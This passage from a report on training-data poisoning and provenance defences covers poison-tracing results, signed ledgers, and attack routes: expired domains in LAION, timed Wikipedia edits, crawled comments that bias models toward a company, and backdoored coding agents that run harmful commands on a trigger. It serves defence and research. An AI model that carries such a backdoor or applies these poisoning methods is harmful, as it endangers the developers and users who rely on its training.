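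| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical objects, such as glasses | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 software files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

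The lowest precision in any test was 98.4% and the lowest recall was 96.8%. By contrast, influence estimates for single examples had precision and recall below 69% against BadNets on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four processors. Shan and colleagues think single-example estimates do badly because poisons work as a group and each contributes little.

The poisons that the method missed in the glasses test contributed little to the attack. Removing them from the training data lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of poisons chosen at random. Attempts to evade the tracing reduced precision and recall by less than 4%.

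High precision matters here because a false positive could lead to a false accusation. In the first row of the table, 10% of the 50,000 images were poisons, so the method would have flagged about 4,945 poisons and 25 clean images. If the ledger traced nearly all of the poisons to supplier B and the clean images to a dozen other suppliers, the culprit would be fairly clear, but less so if the poisons had come from hundreds of websites. The source may also be a breached server instead of a supplier. An attacker could break in after the developer has filtered the data but before training starts, and comparing the hashes recorded at each stage would show where the data changed.

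These figures are much better than those for most checks on suspect data, partly because the task is easier. The defender starts with an example of the attack, so the method can't help a developer who hasn't noticed one. It also assumes that poison caused the attack and makes up no more than half the training data. The tests used classifiers trained on data with a substantial share of poison (10% by default in the attacks with wrong labels), not language models trained on millions of documents with a few hundred poisoned ones among them.

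In federated learning, the aim is to find the malicious contributor. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present what they call the first method for doing so after an attack. In their experiments, defences during training often helped little when many contributors were malicious.

### Official guidance and adoption

The most detailed official advice, 2025 guidance from NSA and its partner agencies, recommends a signed, append-only database of changes to the data. The original data should be signed, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. A lasting change, such as cropping a picture, should create a new entry. The developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

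One stated aim is that no single entity can manipulate the data undetected. If one company holds all the keys and the only copy of the log, a signed database doesn't achieve this without outside witnesses or something equivalent. The agencies acknowledge that developers sometimes need to delete old data, but a ledger that stores only hashes and descriptions can keep its history after the data are gone.

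The agencies also want buyers to consider requiring formal certification that datasets and models contain no known compromised data. This gives modest assurance, because a supplier can honestly certify data containing poison that nobody has found.

The agencies concede that text and pictures gathered directly from the web often have no trusted original to hash. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the rule would also exclude anything that appears only once. The agencies advise organizations that can't properly check web-crawled data to avoid using it until there are better ways to establish trust.

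The NIST taxonomy's advice to clean data before protecting it also applies to ledgers. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a page in a guide to AI security, is less specific than the agencies' guidance. It lists signatures, hashes, certificates and checks of a document's metadata, and tools such as the CycloneDX Machine Learning Bill of Materials. Much of the page summarises advice from companies that sell related products or services, and it doesn't explain how to combine the methods into a ledger.

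Developers have had some of these tools for years. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) reported that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their training data, but typically made general, unverifiable claims in the documents published with their models. The paper is three years old, so it is weak evidence about current practice. Buyers may also lack a standard to ask for. Sackley of the University of Southampton writes in an opinion article, *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, that Britain has no standard or certification process that defines a trusted training dataset.

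## Which poisoning attacks do hashes and ledgers miss?

Whether a hash reveals poison depends mainly on when the poison enters the data. Checking the data against the first trusted hash, the earliest one that somebody computed honestly and stored out of an attacker's reach, reveals later changes but not poison that was already there. A dishonest supplier, or a thief with the supplier's key, can also produce a valid hash and signature for a poisoned dataset.

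### Changes after the first trusted hash

If an employee swaps a shard after the developer has hashed it, the hashes won't match and the training program will stop, however natural the replacement looks. But the program has to check the same copy that it trains on. If it checks the shards on Friday and reads them from the disk again on Saturday, the employee can swap one in between without being noticed.

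Outsiders have a similar chance with datasets that consist of web links, because anyone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the pictures on it. The table shows how much Carlini and colleagues found for sale in 2023. The last column is calculated from each dataset's size, and the figures for what $1,000 buys are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
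|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of lapsed domains, but newer ones are so large that a smaller share contains far more images. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60. Some attacks need fewer. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose captions suited the attack, and trained a model on it. The model gave the targeted picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases.

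An attacker who buys a domain today can affect only future downloads, but people still download these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. Even a new dataset can include expired domains. The makers of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting its links, and on the day it came out, $1,000 would have bought enough domains to control 0.1% of it.

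The remedy is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each picture beside its link, so that the download program can discard any picture that doesn't match. Only two of the ten datasets in the original study had such hashes, and most of the download scripts didn't check them. LAION-5B came with hashes of the web addresses and captions, which stay the same when somebody replaces the picture. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who then added picture hashes to six of the datasets. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program.

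Hashes protect less when they are added after a dataset's release. Carlini and colleagues supplied backup hashes for datasets they had original or nearly original copies of. If somebody had replaced a picture before the team downloaded it, the hash would match the replacement.

### False alarms from harmless changes

Harmless changes to images, such as resizing, are very common on the web. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC-3M images from 2018 with what the same links returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available.

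Nearly all of those mismatches would be false alarms. If an attacker had spent $1,000 on CC-3M's expired domains, about one mismatch in 700 would have come from the attack. The check would still have caught every replaced picture, so it works for a developer who can discard all the mismatches, but it is much less useful for finding out whether an attack has taken place.

Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for real attacks. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed within nine months of its release. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing that looked malicious. In CC-3M, they found one domain whose owner and pictures had both changed, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements.

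A perceptual hash, which changes little or not at all when a picture changes slightly, would raise fewer false alarms. But researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a picture to make its perceptual hash match. A developer can avoid the mismatches by keeping its own copy of the pictures from the first download. For LAION-5B, that takes several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy law may prevent the developer from sharing the copy.

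### Edits made just before a snapshot

The English Wikipedia produces snapshots twice a month. The software takes nearly a day to work through the articles, always in the same order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. In 18 months of edit records, they also found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

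Combining the two, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. They calculated this figure and did not test it by making edits. Bans and limits on rapid editing would lower it, while repeated attempts on the same article would raise it. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

If a snapshot contains a bad edit, its hash covers that edit too, so the poisoned copy passes the check. The hash can even make the problem harder to fix. Moderators soon correct the live article, but making the same correction in the snapshot causes a hash mismatch, so a careful user keeps the poisoned text.

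### Comments that a crawler collects

An attacker doesn't need to know any schedule if the text stays online until a crawler arrives. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poison in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and replaced existing comments with poison. They then ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

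| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five | 0.13% |

The result is larger than it may sound, given that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The filters score whole pages, and the poison averaged 37.5 words, so the scores depended mostly on the surrounding text. Pages with poison passed the filters 5.5% of the time, not far below the 7.2% for the same kind of page with its natural comments. In the same simulation, advertisements could not deliver poison because their text doesn't appear in the version of the page that Common Crawl stores.

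The 0.13% estimate is probably too high for a real attack. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live websites, and some sites that allow comments block or delete automated ones. The estimate also covers only one cleaning process. They calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a dataset. They take the figure of 250 from the gibberish experiments, where each poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens. A 37.5-word comment has perhaps 50, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much text.

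Graf and colleagues then tested how such comments affect a model. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text containing short exchanges that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. The score is how often a model gave a statement favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without poison scored between 51% and 57%, and the table shows how many percentage points the poison added.

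| Parameters | Before fine-tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After fine-tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the largest model was almost as biased at 0.01% poison as at 0.1%. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and the remaining two or three points could be chance, since there were only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies. By contrast, the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived clean post-training and grew stronger with model size. This fits the idea that clean data counteracts a general preference more than it counteracts a rare trigger.

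The highest poison rate is also unrealistic for comments. If documents average 1,680 tokens, one 50-token comment in 0.13% of them would make up only about 0.004% of the text. The two lower rates are a better guide, but they still assume an attacker who reaches a large share of the web's comment sections.

A ledger helps a little here because it can record the page's address and crawl date, so a developer who later learns of a comment campaign can find the affected pages. But an entry that correctly gives the website as the source of the page is misleading about the comment, which a stranger wrote.

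### Suppliers who sign poisoned data

Carlini and colleagues' defences assume that a dataset's maintainers are honest. Without that assumption, a valid signature shows only who is responsible. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post from November, discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on the victim's computer. The danger is greatest for coding agents, because they run commands as part of their normal work.

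*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory demonstration that shares three authors with the post, fine-tuned two small Qwen3.5 models on about 2,400 coding tasks. It added poisoned examples that taught the models to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared in a file or other material they were reading. Each poisoned example came with a matching clean one, so the poisoned share of the final training data was lower than the ratio of poisoned examples to original tasks.

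| Poisons per 100 original tasks | Share of final training data | Success on unfamiliar software projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0% |
| 25 | 17% | 33–63% |
| 50 | 25% | 84–95% |

The row for ten poisons covers only one of the three harmful commands, and the other rows cover all three. This attack needs a lot of poison. When Syros and colleagues removed the passages of written reasoning that mentioned the trigger, success on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Somebody who read the training data would probably notice such passages. But in this scenario the attacker also trains the model and publishes only the finished version, so the victim has no data to read, and the model's hash and signature would both be valid.

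A poisoned model might even score higher than the original on ordinary tests. After a further round of training on clean tasks, the smaller poisoned model scored 35.6% on a test of command-line work, compared with 31.0% for the original model. The extra training, which the original didn't get, probably explains the improvement, but a buyer comparing scores wouldn't know that.

### Stolen credentials and false entries

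In June 2026, attackers hijacked the credentials that an automated system used to publish packages under a Red Hat name, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, an account of the Miasma worm by the security company NSFOCUS. The attackers released more than 90 malicious versions of 32 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The packages carried genuine supply-chain signatures because the attackers had used the real publishing system.

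Days later the worm reached Microsoft. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, reports that somebody used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious files to one of the company's code repositories, and that GitHub disabled 73 repositories in response. The files stole credentials from developers who opened the repository in certain coding tools, including AI agents. Both incidents show that malicious software can carry a valid signature, but they aren't evidence that anyone has poisoned a training set this way.

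A public log can help the owner of a stolen signing key notice the theft. If users accept only datasets that appear in the log, the thief has to add an entry, and the owner can see a release that they never made. This works only if the owner checks the log regularly, and it doesn't protect developers who train on the data before the owner raises the alarm. If the owner can date the theft, users can then use the order of the log's entries to identify the releases signed before it, which are still trustworthy.

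An auditor can expose a false entry about how a program processed data by rerunning the program, but a false entry about where the data came from is harder to expose. If a supplier records that 10,000 reviews came from a cinema's website but wrote 250 of them itself, an auditor would need the cinema's own records to find out.

### What the other defences cost

Hashes can't help with poison that arrives before the reference copy is made, so the remaining option is to make it harder to get poison into that copy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, a change that would take almost no effort. Moderators take an average of 2.5 hours to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot about 89.5% of the time. The other 10.5% of edits would still get through. They estimate 6.5% for the existing system, but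 that figure is deliberately low and the 10.5% is a rough average, so comparing them doesn't show how much randomising would help.

Delay looks more promising. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. About half the reversions in the edit records came within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share of vandalism that gets through would fall from 50% to 10%. A day's delay hardly matters to a developer whose training run lasts months. But somebody has to decide which moderators to trust, and waiting doesn't help against an edit that nobody recognises as malicious. Articles and languages with few moderators would benefit least.

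A developer can also favour sources with a good reputation. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in, or removing comments before training. Removing comments would discard useful discussions along with the poison, and Graf and colleagues didn't measure the effect on the resulting models. Reputation is also unreliable when a domain has changed owners, since attackers buy expired domains partly because they are trusted. A developer could reset a domain's reputation when its registration changes, but this would cause some false alarms. In CC-3M, two domains appeared to have new owners when the old owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily.

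Limiting how much any one source contributes would stop an attacker who controls a single website. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so a developer might accept at most 100 documents per domain. In a collection of 155 million documents with Dolma 3's proportions, Wikipedia would supply about 104,000, and the limit would discard 99.9% of them. An attacker with three domains could still get 250 documents in. Exempting well-known sites would keep Wikipedia's documents, but it would also exempt the sites where a malicious edit or comment would help an attacker most. A percentage limit would also allow more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, while some attacks need hardly any more.

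Comparing independent copies works when the poison is temporary. A developer could keep only the text that appears in two successive Wikipedia snapshots, which would remove any edit that moderators had undone in between. The developer would have to wait up to 19 days, store both copies, and discard everything new. Graf and colleagues propose a similar comparison between crawls that treats comments added since the last crawl as riskier. An attacker can defeat both methods by posting early and waiting, if nobody removes the text.

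Comparing the hashes of separately downloaded copies can also miss poisoning. If two companies download a picture after an attacker has bought its domain, they will get the same poisoned file and their hashes will match. A copy from before the sale would have a different hash, but a mismatch doesn't prove poisoning, because the hash also changes when a website resizes its pictures.

### What each method can establish

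| How the poison gets in | Hash | Ledger | Statistical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a shard after its first trusted hash | Shows that the bytes have changed | Narrows down the stage at which they changed | May flag the new examples, but can miss ordinary-looking ones |
| A domain's new owner replaces a linked picture | Shows a change if the list includes picture hashes, but harmless changes look the same | Gives the address and the date of the download | May flag a picture that doesn't fit its caption |
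| An editor changes an article just before a snapshot | Shows only that the developer's copy matches the snapshot | Gives the snapshot's date, so that someone can compare later versions | Little, if the edit reads like ordinary text |
| A stranger posts a comment and a crawler collects it | Shows only that the developer's copy matches the crawl | Gives the page and date, but usually not the commenter | Little, because the comment is a small part of the page |
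| A supplier poisons the data before signing | Shows that the delivery is what the supplier signed | Identifies the supplier and the models trained on the data | May find plentiful poison, if most of the data are clean |
| A thief publishes poisoned data with a stolen key | Matches the thief's version, but not a hash saved from the genuine one | Names the wrong signer, though the key's owner may notice the entry | Depends on the poison, whoever signed it |
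| A supplier records a false source or cleaning step | Nothing about whether the entry is true | Exposes a false cleaning step if an auditor can rerun it, but not a false source | Can test the data, but not the entry |
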